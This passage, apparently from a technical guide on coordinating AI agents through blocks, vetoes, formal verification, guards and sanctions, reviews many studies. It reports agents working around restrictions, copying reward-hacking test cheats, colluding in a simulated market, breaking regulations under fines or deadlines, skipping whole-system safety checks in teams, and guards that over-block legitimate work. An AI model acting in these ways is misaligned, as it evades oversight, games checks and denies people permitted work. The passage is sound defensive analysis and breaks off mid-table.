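Bargaining gets worse when several parties can each refuse. In 1998, the legal scholar Michael Heller described the "tragedy of the anticommons", in which people underuse a resource because too many owners can exclude them. For example, agents might want to query a customer database when several teams can each refuse access and each sells its consent at its own price.

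Let the value of a query be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let P be the sum of the teams' prices. A query goes ahead if it is worth at least P, so the share that goes ahead is Q = 1 − P, which is a linear demand curve. Team i sets its price pᵢ to maximise its revenue, pᵢ(1 − P), taking the other prices as given. The best price satisfies:

1 − P − pᵢ = 0

All the teams therefore charge the same price p, and P = np. Substituting gives p = 1/(n + 1), so the share of queries that goes ahead is:

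Q = 1 − n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

| Teams that can refuse | Queries that go ahead | Combined revenue per possible query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 17% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.08 |

The teams lose revenue too, because each ignores the sales that the others lose because of its price. If ten teams sold their consent jointly at a single price, use would rise from 9% to 50%. The calculation assumes that queries do no harm, so the efficient share is 100%. If queries cause harm, a price that covers the harm is useful, but ten separately chosen prices are unlikely to add up to that price.

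### Whether ethics review needs a binding veto

Sahoo and colleagues argue that ethics review of AI research fails because reviewers can describe a danger but cannot stop it. Responsibility is spread over researchers, universities and funders, and an institution that turns down military money is at a disadvantage to one that accepts it. A written assessment can then replace a decision. In one of their examples, a committee of eight could veto a transfer or deployment by five votes, on grounds fixed in advance, while researchers remained free to investigate and publish.

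Their best precedent is medical research in the United States, where ethics boards must approve in advance any federally funded study on people, and an institution without a working board can lose its federal funding. The nuclear precedent is weaker. The number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, well below the 20 to 30 that some models predicted. But the regime also relied on inspections and sanctions, and it did not prevent North Korea from withdrawing in 2003.

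They also offer a toy model, in which harm on a scale of 0 to 100 is:

harm = 100(1 − Dρr)

D is the amount of ethics review, ρ is how enforceable its findings are, and r is how much restraint institutions show. Without a veto, the default settings give ρ = 0.95<sup>5</sup>/6 ≈ 0.13 for a chain of six actors, and competition gives r = 0.15. Full review (D = 1) then leaves harm at 98. With a veto, the model simply sets ρ to 1 and r to the level the veto requires. The table shows the results if the veto requires r = 0.8 but is less than fully enforceable.

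| Enforceability of the veto (ρ) | Harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 60 |
| 0.13 | 90 |

Most of the benefit comes from assuming full enforcement, which the paper's appendix gives reasons to doubt. People can copy released code and share it elsewhere, lie about how they will use it, or work in a country where the restriction has no force. The harm formula also leaves out the useful work that a mistaken veto would stop.

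Sahoo and colleagues are right that a reviewer who cannot stop an act leaves the decision to someone else. But a veto works only to the extent that it can be enforced. At the release slot, ρ can be close to 1 because every release has to pass through the deployment software. ρ is likely to be much lower for a model that anyone can download.

### Deadlock from a forbidden condition

Agents often recover from a refusal, as in the POLIS experiment, but they can get stuck when the other party will lift a block only if they do something forbidden. Suppose S will approve R's fix only after R sends it customer records, which R must not share. Both agents are following their rules, and they could exchange messages indefinitely.

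In *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Nakatsu and Wang (2026) created this kind of deadlock in a simulated sale. A team of agents tried to get a meeting with an artificial investment executive whose decisions followed fixed rules. The executive demanded that they use a link to sign a confidentiality agreement, which their instructions forbade. A detector flagged a deadlock when the agents sent a message without the link and the reply contained it, and it flagged one in all 15 runs.

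| What happened after detection | Meetings obtained |
|---|---|
| The run ended | 0 of 5 |
| The software erased the agents' history and sent a fixed message | 5 of 5 |
| The same, but a model first tried to write the message | 5 of 5 |

In the third group, all five of the model's messages failed an automatic check for required terms, so the software sent the fixed message instead. A reviewer running on the same model had approved four of them. A condition that code can check should therefore not be left to a model's judgement.

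Nakatsu and Wang conclude that fixed recovery works where steering by a model alone does not, but their experiment did not test that comparison. The software stopped the first group as soon as it detected the deadlock, so those agents had no chance to resolve it through further discussion. The researchers also wrote the fixed message to meet the executive's known conditions for an exception, and they did not test whether it would have worked without erasing the history. The experiment does show that software can break a foreseen deadlock with little computation if someone has prepared a way out, since the fixed message needed no model calls.

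The company can prepare such an exit for R by listing the conditions that R is never allowed to meet. If S asks for customer records, the software should recognise the request and offer a fixed alternative, such as letting S run its test inside the system that holds the records. If S refuses, the software should send the dispute to the on-call engineer.

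## Test the whole specification before relying on it

Rules that each make sense alone can still combine to leave the release slot empty or allow a forbidden release. The company should test the complete set of rules in every situation that can arise before any agent relies on it.

### Write the requirements as properties

A program can check a finished specification against the three requirements once they are written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), "always" means now and at every later moment, and "eventually" means now or at some later moment. Let free(x) mean that agent x is eligible and unblocked.

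| Requirement | In temporal logic |
|---|---|
| No agent's release starts while that agent is blocked | always ¬(blocked(R) ∧ starts(R)), and the same for F |
| R and F are never both cleared | always ¬(cleared(R) ∧ cleared(F)) |
| If R or F is free, one of them is cleared | always ((free(R) ∨ free(F)) → (cleared(R) ∨ cleared(F))) |

None of these formulas protects F from starvation, because clearing R every time satisfies all three. A company that promises F a turn if F stays free after asking needs a fourth:

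always ((requests(F) ∧ always free(F)) → eventually cleared(F))

Reading the logs of a running system cannot establish that these properties hold. *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Logan and Dastani, 2018) describes a method that gives one of three verdicts on a log. The log violates a norm if no continuation could satisfy it, satisfies the norm if every continuation would, and is otherwise inconclusive. A log that shows two agents cleared at once violates the second requirement, but a log that doesn't is inconclusive because this could still happen. No log can show "F eventually gets a turn" to be false, since the turn might still come, but a log could do so if the company changed "eventually" to "within 24 hours".

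### Explore every reachable state

A model checker can test the properties in advance, using a description of the system's states and the steps between them. For the release slot, a state might record whether each agent is idle, waiting or cleared, and whether S is blocking it. The checker starts in the initial state and follows every step that any party could take until it finds no new states. If a property fails, the checker returns the steps that led to the failure.

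The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of agents, as can the number of action combinations in Shi's logic. If each agent has three possible statuses and two block settings, two agents have 36 combined states and ten have about 60 million, though many of these may be unreachable.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the number of states and the time involved in checking protocols that a language model wrote for 48 coordination tasks. In the tasks about a shared codebase, the number of states rose from 525 with three agents to 2.1 million with seven. The checker still finished each task in under a minute. At that speed, a company with three agents and one slot can run the check each time it changes a rule.

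Only 30 of the 48 protocols passed at the first attempt. For the other 18, the software gave the model the failing steps and asked for a repair, and each passed within four repairs. Deadlocks prompted 20 of the 29 repairs. In six cases, a coordinating agent finished after a set number of messages, but another agent sent an extra message because its tool had failed, and no agent would read it.

In a comparison on 15 tasks, agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with checked protocols and 31.1% with unchecked ones. Some agents with checked protocols still got stuck because the software running them did not enforce the order of steps, so they could depart from the protocol. Xia and colleagues did not check that every agent eventually gets a turn, because a reviewer may legitimately keep rejecting work. The release slot needs that check if the company has promised F a turn.

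Some systems prevent deadlock by design. For example, *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) derives each agent's part from one chart of all the messages, which guarantees that the message-passing cannot deadlock. The guarantee does not cover the models' outputs, the tools' results or the success of the task.

Alechina and colleagues divide the verification of norms into four questions:

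- Are the norms consistent?
- Does a given system violate any of them?
- Does a run in progress violate one, or is it about to?
- Once the system enforces the norms, does it still meet its objective?

They report that checking an LTL formula takes time proportional to the model's size but exponential in the formula's length. The formulas for the slot are short, so the number of states affects checking time more.

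A checker can answer the last of the four questions by deleting every forbidden step from the model and testing the objective on what remains. The methods in the survey assume that the norms never forbid every step. That assumption is too weak for the release slot because waiting is usually permitted. If every agent waits forever, the system still has a next step, so a standard deadlock check may pass it. The company therefore has to check the third requirement explicitly.

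Questions about what a group can guarantee, such as whether R and S can together get a fix released whatever F does, are harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such questions are tractable if every agent can observe the whole state. If agents observe only part of it and remember everything they observe, no algorithm can answer every such question. Language-model agents are usually in that position, since they cannot observe each other's reasoning. A drafter can keep the problem solvable by limiting the number of steps in the model.

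### A state that passes every rule and clears nobody

Suppose the company adopts a rule that no agent may release twice in a row, to stop R from monopolising the slot. R releases a fix that turns out to be faulty, and has a correction ready. F has nothing to release, and S has raised no block.

| Rule | Result in this state |
|---|---|
| A blocked agent may not release | Passes, because nobody is blocked |
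| At most one agent may be cleared | Passes, because nobody is cleared |
| No agent may release twice in a row | Passes, because R is waiting |
| R may release fixes for live faults | Passes, because a permission does not require a release |

Every rule passes, yet E \ B = {R} and C is empty. The service stays broken until F happens to release something.

A model checker would return the short path to this state, and the drafter could add "unless no other agent is waiting" to the rule about turns. The next check would fail in a state where F is waiting but S is blocking it. Changing the exception to "unless no other unblocked agent is waiting" handles both cases.

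The drafter could also hide the failure by accident. If "eligible" included having the next turn, R would not be eligible, and the third requirement would hold trivially. The definition of eligibility should therefore leave out the rule for choosing between agents. The checker should list every state in which the service has a live fault and no agent is free, so that somebody can decide whether each state is acceptable.

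### When approved actions add up to a violation

Even if the rules pass these checks, a guard that examines each action separately can miss a violation that builds up over several actions, as in the earlier example of R's $200 budget. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this with an agent that ran on Qwen3-30B and handled a user's calendar. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but together they could exceed the amount the user had consented to.

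| Guard | Runs that exceeded the limit |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| Compares each action with the declared purpose | 20 of 60 |
| Adds up the disclosures so far | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be due to chance. The guard that kept a running total blocked none of 120 harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so how often the fault occurs depends on the model.

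R could get around a 50-line limit during a freeze in the same way, by splitting a 150-line change into three releases. A running total catches such faults because the whole violation appears in one run.

### Faults that appear only when two runs are compared

Other faults don't appear in any single run. In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to find a time for a team meeting and lets it share which times the user is free or busy. The assistant can also read why the user is busy, but may not let those reasons affect what it discloses.

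| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Times when the user is free | Same | Same |
| Reason the user is busy at one time | Ordinary meeting | Confidential interview |
| Slot the assistant offers | 10 | 11 |

The user is free in both slots, so either offer looks fine alone. Together, the runs show that the confidential reason changed the offer. The rule against this covers every pair of runs, t and t′:

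if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here low(t) is the task and other ordinary inputs, and hi(t) is the private information that the agent can read. D picks out the part of that information the agent may use, in this case when the user is free or busy. obs(t) is what the agent discloses, and α keeps only the details that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. In words, two runs with the same ordinary inputs and the same usable private information must disclose the same thing.

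Pandey and colleagues prove that a guard which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm misses every violation of this rule. The proof is short:

1. Any run satisfies the rule when paired with itself, because its inputs and disclosures are identical to its own.
2. No run is therefore a violation by itself, so flagging one would be a false alarm.
3. A guard that never raises a false alarm cannot flag any run, so it detects nothing.

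The proof does not depend on how the guard reaches its decisions, so a better model would not help.

Pandey and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge the scheduling violation one action at a time, in ten scenarios with three repetitions each. Eight models never blocked it. Kimi-K2.6 blocked an action in 3 of 30 cases, but also in 1 of 30 harmless cases. All nine models blocked an obvious attempt to forward data to an outsider every time, so leniency alone does not explain the missed violations. When the models could read both runs, eight flagged the violation in all 30 cases and Llama-4-Maverick did so in 17. Pandey and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for harmless pairs, so the result does not establish how well such a comparison would work in practice.

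The theorem leaves several defences open. If false alarms are acceptable, a guard can block everything an agent tries to disclose after reading private reasons, though this also stops a lot of legitimate work. An auditor can compare runs, but a language model's answers vary at random, so the comparison gives only statistical evidence. Often the best option is to withhold the reasons from the agent. If the assistant receives only the free and busy times, the reasons cannot affect its offer.

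The theorem also does not imply that agents commit this fault often. The researchers detected no leak in 80 scheduling runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They seemed to find one in their first analysis, but the apparent leak came from a program that counted a word whose phrasing differed between the two conditions.

The company could use paired runs to test whether S treats teams equally, submitting the same flawed change many times under each team's name and comparing how often S blocks it. S might block F's releases for real flaws but let similar flaws pass when they come from R. A guard that requires a reproducible flaw would accept each of these blocks, because each looks justified on its own.

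### Test refusals and permissions in pairs

A guard that refuses everything gets full marks on a test that contains only forbidden actions. *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) pairs each forbidden use of some information with an authorised use that the task requires. Some pairs keep the task and information the same but reverse the permission. Others put two similar pieces of information in one task and permit the use of only one.

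The score for a pair is (1 − d) × a, where d is 1 if the forbidden use goes through and 0 otherwise, and a is 1 if the authorised use goes through and 0 otherwise.

| Guard | d | a | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Allows everything | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distinguishes the two uses | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In one of their experiments, several agents each held part of some protected information, as if one had "12" and another "34" from the access code 1234. Another agent then proposed to use the complete value. The guard allowed 413 of 480 forbidden uses when it checked each fragment separately, but none when it checked the fragments together. It allowed 459 of 480 authorised uses in both cases, so the better protection did not come from refusing more legitimate work.

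In another experiment, an attacker had up to 24 attempts to extract a forbidden value while the agent still had to supply a similar, authorised one. Each row of the table covers 1,152 runs.

| Method | Forbidden value withheld | Pairs with both results correct |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all values of a sensitive type alike | 88% | 0% |
| Identify each value and its permission | 98% | 97% |
| Also use software to delete the forbidden value | 100% | Over 99% |

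The method in the top row never both supplied the authorised value and withheld the forbidden one, though it looks fairly good when judged on refusals alone.

These figures come from constructed scenarios, and the 100% figure applies only to exact copies of the value. The guard also let an action through if it could not identify which protected record the fragments belonged to. With a record split among 15 agents, that happened in 19 of 168 cases. Refusing every action when the record is unclear would have stopped those actions, but it would also stop authorised ones.

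In a study cited by Dantas and colleagues, guards blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. This supports measuring both blocked unsafe actions and safe, correct task completion. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low because it comes from one study of one kind of task.

For the release slot, each pair should change a single fact:

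| The guard should refuse | The guard should allow |
|---|---|
| R releases a fix while S's block stands | R releases the same fix after the block ends |
| F releases a change during a freeze | F releases the same change after the freeze |
| D releases a fix after the team revokes R's authority | D releases the same fix before the revocation |
| R releases after S crashes during its check | R releases after S finishes its check and does not object |

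### Proofs begin after translation

A model checker works on formal rules, so if somebody mistranslates what the company wants, the checker may correctly prove the wrong property. Take the sentence "F may not release unless S approves". A drafter could write it in two ways:

- always (starts(F) → approved), which lets F release only while S's approval stands
- ¬starts(F) until approved, which lets F release at any time after S first approves, even if S has since withdrawn its approval

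The second formula also wrongly requires S to approve eventually. In standard LTL, "p until q" is true only if q happens at some point, so the formula is false if S never approves, even though S is free to refuse.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes how GPT-4o mistranslated "unless" in an aerospace requirement, treating it as a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". Specialists can make mistakes too. Alechina and colleagues criticise a published formalisation of a privacy law that represented "collecting the data is permitted" as "someone will eventually collect the data". The same method would turn "R may release" into a prediction that R will release.

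A formula can be grammatical and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated descriptions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. About 96% of the translations had valid syntax, but only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. In one study of LTL, between 44% and 86% of translations were correct, depending on how the researchers resolved ambiguities. These figures come from few studies, and newer models may do better.

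Errors that omit or weaken a requirement are especially dangerous for a system of blocks. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports 32 errors that left out part of a requirement and 23 that could make a formula true despite a violation. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) identifies missing prohibitions as a security-critical error in generated policies. If a translator leaves out the freeze, the remaining rules may all be consistent, but the guard will let F release during the freeze.

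Checks on a policy's form rarely catch such errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that five structural tests caught only 9.2% of the errors an earlier project had planted in correct policies. A better check is to have someone who has not read the formal rules write the paired tests from the original English. A missing freeze would then show up as a release that the guard should have refused.

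Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *FAVA*, state explicitly where their guarantee starts. FAVA is a guard that processes a request in four steps:

1. A language model extracts the task's intent, resources, actions and conditions from text.
2. Ordinary software converts them into a graph of permissions and data flows.
3. A solver checks whether the proposed action would break any rule encoded for that graph.
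4. A gateway allows or blocks the action.

If the graph and the formal policy are accurate and every action passes through the gateway, the solver will not approve a flow that the policy forbids. This guarantee begins only once the graph exists, so it does not cover the extraction. In one coding task, the model missed a repository's rules on tests and exports, so the solver had no rule to apply and approved the action. In another case, the model mistook an offensive quotation inside an apology for new abuse, and FAVA blocked a legitimate message.

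FAVA made the right decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. It missed only seven of the actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked 69 legitimate ones. It allowed 57.7% of legitimate cases overall, and most of the cases it allowed came from a set in which the benchmark supplied labelled evidence. On the two sets of ordinary task descriptions, it allowed 3 of 72 legitimate cases. In one of those sets, 303 of 359 cases should have been blocked, so a keyword filter that blocked everything scored 84.4%, the same as FAVA. The filter would have scored zero on a paired test, where a system must both block the prohibited action and allow its legitimate counterpart.

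The release slot needs less translation than FAVA does, because the company can write its formal rules once, test them and reuse them for every request, whereas FAVA interprets a new task description each time. The software still depends on accurate information, such as the monitoring system's signal that a fault is live.

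## Find out whether agents respect a block

Even a guard that passes every test controls only the acts that go through it. The deployment software can reject R's release while S's block stands, but it can't stop R from describing a new function as a repair, or from telling the on-call engineer that a small fault is an emergency. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that in most cases where Anthropic's model Claude took unintended actions on real websites, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company running R and S therefore has to decide what to do when an agent disregards a block, and to measure how often that happens.

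### Prevent the act or penalise it

The gate on the release slot is a form of regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, under which an agent can still commit a forbidden act, but somebody detects it and imposes a penalty. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024), in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*, set out the jobs that enforcement involves:

- detecting acts that the norms cover
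- judging whether each act broke a norm, and choosing a sanction
- applying the sanction
- checking later whether the sanction worked
- revising the norms and sanctions

Enforcement also needs records of which penalties the rules prescribe and which ones somebody actually applied, so that the company can find penalties that are never enforced. Somebody must also have a duty to apply each penalty. In an example from Yan and colleagues, an agent called Alice has three seconds to finish a task and must pay a fine if she is late, unless she is in an emergency. Another agent, Bob, then has two seconds to apply the fine, and faces removal from the system if he doesn't.

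Regimentation is better for the release itself, because one bad release can do lasting harm and every release passes through the same gate. Enforcement suits acts that software cannot recognise in advance, such as exaggerating a fault.

A fine has little effect on a software agent unless it affects something the agent pursues. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) lists other sanctions, including lower scores, restrictions on what an agent may do and exclusion from the network, which can all escalate after repeated violations. For example, R might have to get approval for every release for a week. A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn from a penalty unless it appears in the text the model reads, so the main effect may be on the team that configures R.

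### When a penalty deters

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterrence. Let g be the gain from a breach, L the loss from the sanction, and p the probability that a breach leads to the sanction. A self-interested agent complies if:

pL > g

Suppose R's team gains 10 credits by passing off a new function as a repair, and the penalty is 40. The company audits half of all releases, and an audit detects 60% of false labels, so p = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The expected sanction is 12, which exceeds the gain. If the company audits only a third of releases, p falls to 0.2 and the expected sanction to 8, which is less than the gain. The penalty would then have to exceed 50 to deter false labels.

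False alarms weaken the deterrent too. If half of releases face an audit and an audit wrongly penalises 10% of honest repairs, an honest team is penalised with probability q = 0.05. What matters is how much a breach adds to the risk:

(p − q)L > g

With p = 0.3, the left side is now 0.25 × 40 = 10. This only equals the gain, so honesty no longer has an advantage. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simulated marketplace. When false complaints became four times as common, the harm that a perfectly rational dishonest seller could still cause rose from 0.023 to 0.125 on the paper's scale.

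A larger penalty achieves nothing if nobody can verify a breach. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) simulated agents that could profit by misreporting what they had seen. Auditing a tenth of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%. When audits could not identify fabrications, none of four levels of sanction raised accuracy. Han programmed these agents to respond to incentives. Llama and Mistral models used in their place reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions, so the study does not establish whether audits deter real models.

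Real models don't reliably follow the formula. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required them to choose a supplier with an environmental certificate, but breaking it saved $2,400. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. It returned to 100% when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely. Apparently, the model treated the small fine as a cost to weigh against the savings, rather than treating the rule as a prohibition. Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48%, but five models stayed at 100%, so Okamoto and colleagues overstate the result by calling the drop substantial across all the models. The company should test its own model with and without the penalty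 in the prompt, and avoid announcing a penalty smaller than the gain.

Letting R and F punish each other is unlikely to help. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares models with people in a game about contributing to a common fund. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about twelve tokens, but lowered the models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

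### Written principles against penalties in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested enforcement in a market where two firms, each run by a language model, could sell the same two products. In each round the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. They could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product and facing little competition. They could not exchange messages, but they saw the results of up to 30 earlier rounds and kept notes.

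The experiment compared three regimes. In one, the firms had no rules beyond maximising profit. In another, the prompt included written principles that forbade collusion, with no consequences attached. In the last, a public graph listed every status a firm could have, the penalties, and the permitted moves between statuses:

1. An active firm that showed signs of collusion received a warning.
2. A warned firm could incur a fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200.
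3. A fined firm could face suspension, during which it produced nothing.

The graph also included routes back to active status. One program compared the firms' output with fixed thresholds, and another carried out only the moves in the graph. Each round, the firms received a notice of their status and advice on how to recover.

The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far the firms specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. They ran each regime 90 times, spread over six pairings of models.

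| Regime | Mean collusion score | Strong or severe collusion | Severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written principles | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Public graph with sanctions | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean score in all six pairings. The written principles reduced collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast (3.20 to 2.40) but increased it between two copies of GPT-5 Mini (2.93 to 3.60).

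The threat of a penalty alone was rarely enough. The software took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The firms under the graph also received new feedback in every round, while the written principles never changed, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalties from that of the feedback. The detector used some of the same measures as the collusion score, so firms could lower their score just by learning what the detector looked for. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

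The market is only a rough guide to blocking. A fine reduced the profit that the firms were told to maximise, but R has no such account for a fine to reduce. Collusion also builds gradually, and the first sanction took effect at about round five on average. A release made despite a block could have done all its damage by then. The result does support the earlier finding by Xie and colleagues that an instruction alone is a weak control when it conflicts with an agent's task. A published ladder of penalties seems worth trying for small, repeated breaches such as false labels, but it cannot replace the gate on releases.

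### Teams in which nobody checks

S's entitlement to block is useless if every agent assumes that another is watching. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was required to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The other task involved a news recommender that had to balance getting views against limiting misinformation.

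Teams generally chose less safety than single agents did. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score above an ordinary team's, with results pooled across five Claude models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
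| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The document set out the system's safety requirements. Naming a lead closed the gap on the sepsis task but hardly helped on the recommender, where even the lead and the document together only partly closed it. Results also varied by model. Mythos Preview, the most capable one, scored 59 points lower in a team than alone on the sepsis task but only 3 points lower on the recommender.

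Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often, so they noticed fewer missed patients, and they were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but the researchers only observed these behaviours and did not assign them, so the figure does not prove that they caused the gap. On the recommender, the figure was 16% and could have been due to chance.

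Each programmer needed a reviewer's approval to finish a part, but reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Letting agents block separate parts may therefore leave the combined result unchecked. The company should make one agent responsible for testing the service as a whole. If it gives that job to S, it can let S demand a correction without letting S change R's code. The experiment did not test a lead with such limited powers.

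### Rejected cheating still spreads

Stopping one agent's breach doesn't stop others from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code always failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An honest agent therefore could not pass, just as an agent that respects a block may have to leave its task undone.

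Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96% to 68%, so news of another agent's punishment was a fairly weak deterrent.

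Vaid suggests that agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission and also learn a working method from the record. Learning the method from the record would explain why agents copy rejected cheats. It would be sensible to log the details of an attempted bypass for operators and keep them out of the record that other agents read, although Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops it from spreading.

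When the record did not label the cheat, an early warning from an honest teammate in the team chat reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But none of 3,055 agents in those networks cheated on a second problem. Behaviour also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

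The company's description of its guard can also lead agents to cheat. When 68 single agents read that their code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated without having seen another agent do so. R's instructions should therefore state what R may release, not only what the deployment software will let through.

### When the written authority is not the real one

People can undermine a block without any agent misbehaving. Suppose the specification lets only the head of security lift S's blocks, but for a year everyone has asked a senior engineer instead. An agent that learns from old messages will treat the engineer's "yes" as clearance. A guard that follows the specification will reject it, and somebody may then lend the engineer the head of security's credentials so that work can continue.

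Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that human judgement used to compensate for gaps between documented and practised authority, and that agents remove that judgement. Shariff proposes a score for the gap, based on decision logs, maps of who influences whom, and structured questioning of staff. Nobody has yet validated the score. A company can start more simply by counting how many of the last 50 blocks the named person actually lifted.

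Models often defer to whoever seems to be in charge. In tests by Okamoto and colleagues, a manager's blanket permission to choose any supplier reduced compliance to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and fine, although a manager cannot waive a state regulation. Urgency reduced compliance even more. When the prompt described the regulation without commanding compliance and mentioned a small fine, a user's deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash.

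A company can also give up a confirmation requirement in steps that each look harmless. Suppose an engineer confirms all 100 releases a week. The company first exempts small changes, which make up 60 of them. It then exempts half of the remaining 40 because R has a good record, and later a quarter of the remaining 20 because they happen at night. Each step removes fewer confirmations than the one before, but only 15 are left.

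Suppose 6% of releases are harmful, spread evenly, and the engineer catches 60% of the harmful ones checked. Then 2.4 harmful releases get through each week with full confirmation, and about 5.5 with 15 confirmations. R's good record also becomes less informative, because nobody checks most of its releases. Each exemption should therefore need approval from whoever set the requirement, and expire unless that person renews it. The company should compare the number of confirmations with the original level, and still check a random sample of exempt releases.

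### When an agent should disobey

Strict obedience is a drawback when a rule is wrong or doesn't fit the situation. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that an intelligent agent should be able to break a norm on purpose, because nobody can write rules for every case. They distinguish four types of disobedience and propose a different response to each.

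| Type | Example | How the agent behaves | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Hides the breach and tries to avoid a penalty | Penalise it and check the monitoring |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Offers a justification and expects no penalty | Record the breach but waive the penalty |
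| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned breastfeeding images to change a platform's rule | Acts openly, explains why and accepts the penalty | Penalise it and consider changing the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off wealth | Acts openly, gives no reason and wants the penalty | Penalise it and review the penalty, but not the rule |

An unintentional breach, such as a release by an agent that never received notice of the block, calls for a milder response. If the evidence does not support an agent's justification, the system treats the breach as direct disobedience.

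Slavkovik and colleagues warn against regimenting everything, because if nobody can break a rule, the people who run the system may never learn that it is bad. At the release slot, however, the software can record R's reason each time it refuses a release, so the company still learns that S's blocks may be wrong without R having to release anything.

The classification also depends heavily on the reasons agents give, and a model can produce a reason for almost anything. In 96% of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, the agent mentioned the regulation it was breaking. The deadlines that persuaded so many models were for an order of toner cartridges, so a system that waived penalties whenever an agent cited urgency would waive far too many. Slavkovik and colleagues require evidence for a justification, but they have not implemented their design, and they assume that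 the institution judging the agent makes no mistakes.

Refusing an order to act is usually safer than acting despite a block. Another of their examples is a robot guide dog that disobeys the command to cross because a car is running a red light. R should similarly be free to refuse an order to release a fix it considers dangerous. If R thinks S's block is wrong, it should appeal to the on-call engineer, who can lift it. In case nobody answers at night, the company can authorise a limited action in advance, such as returning the service to its last working version.

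### Signs an operator can measure

The deployment log and the state of the service provide most of the evidence an operator needs.

| Sign | How to measure it | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
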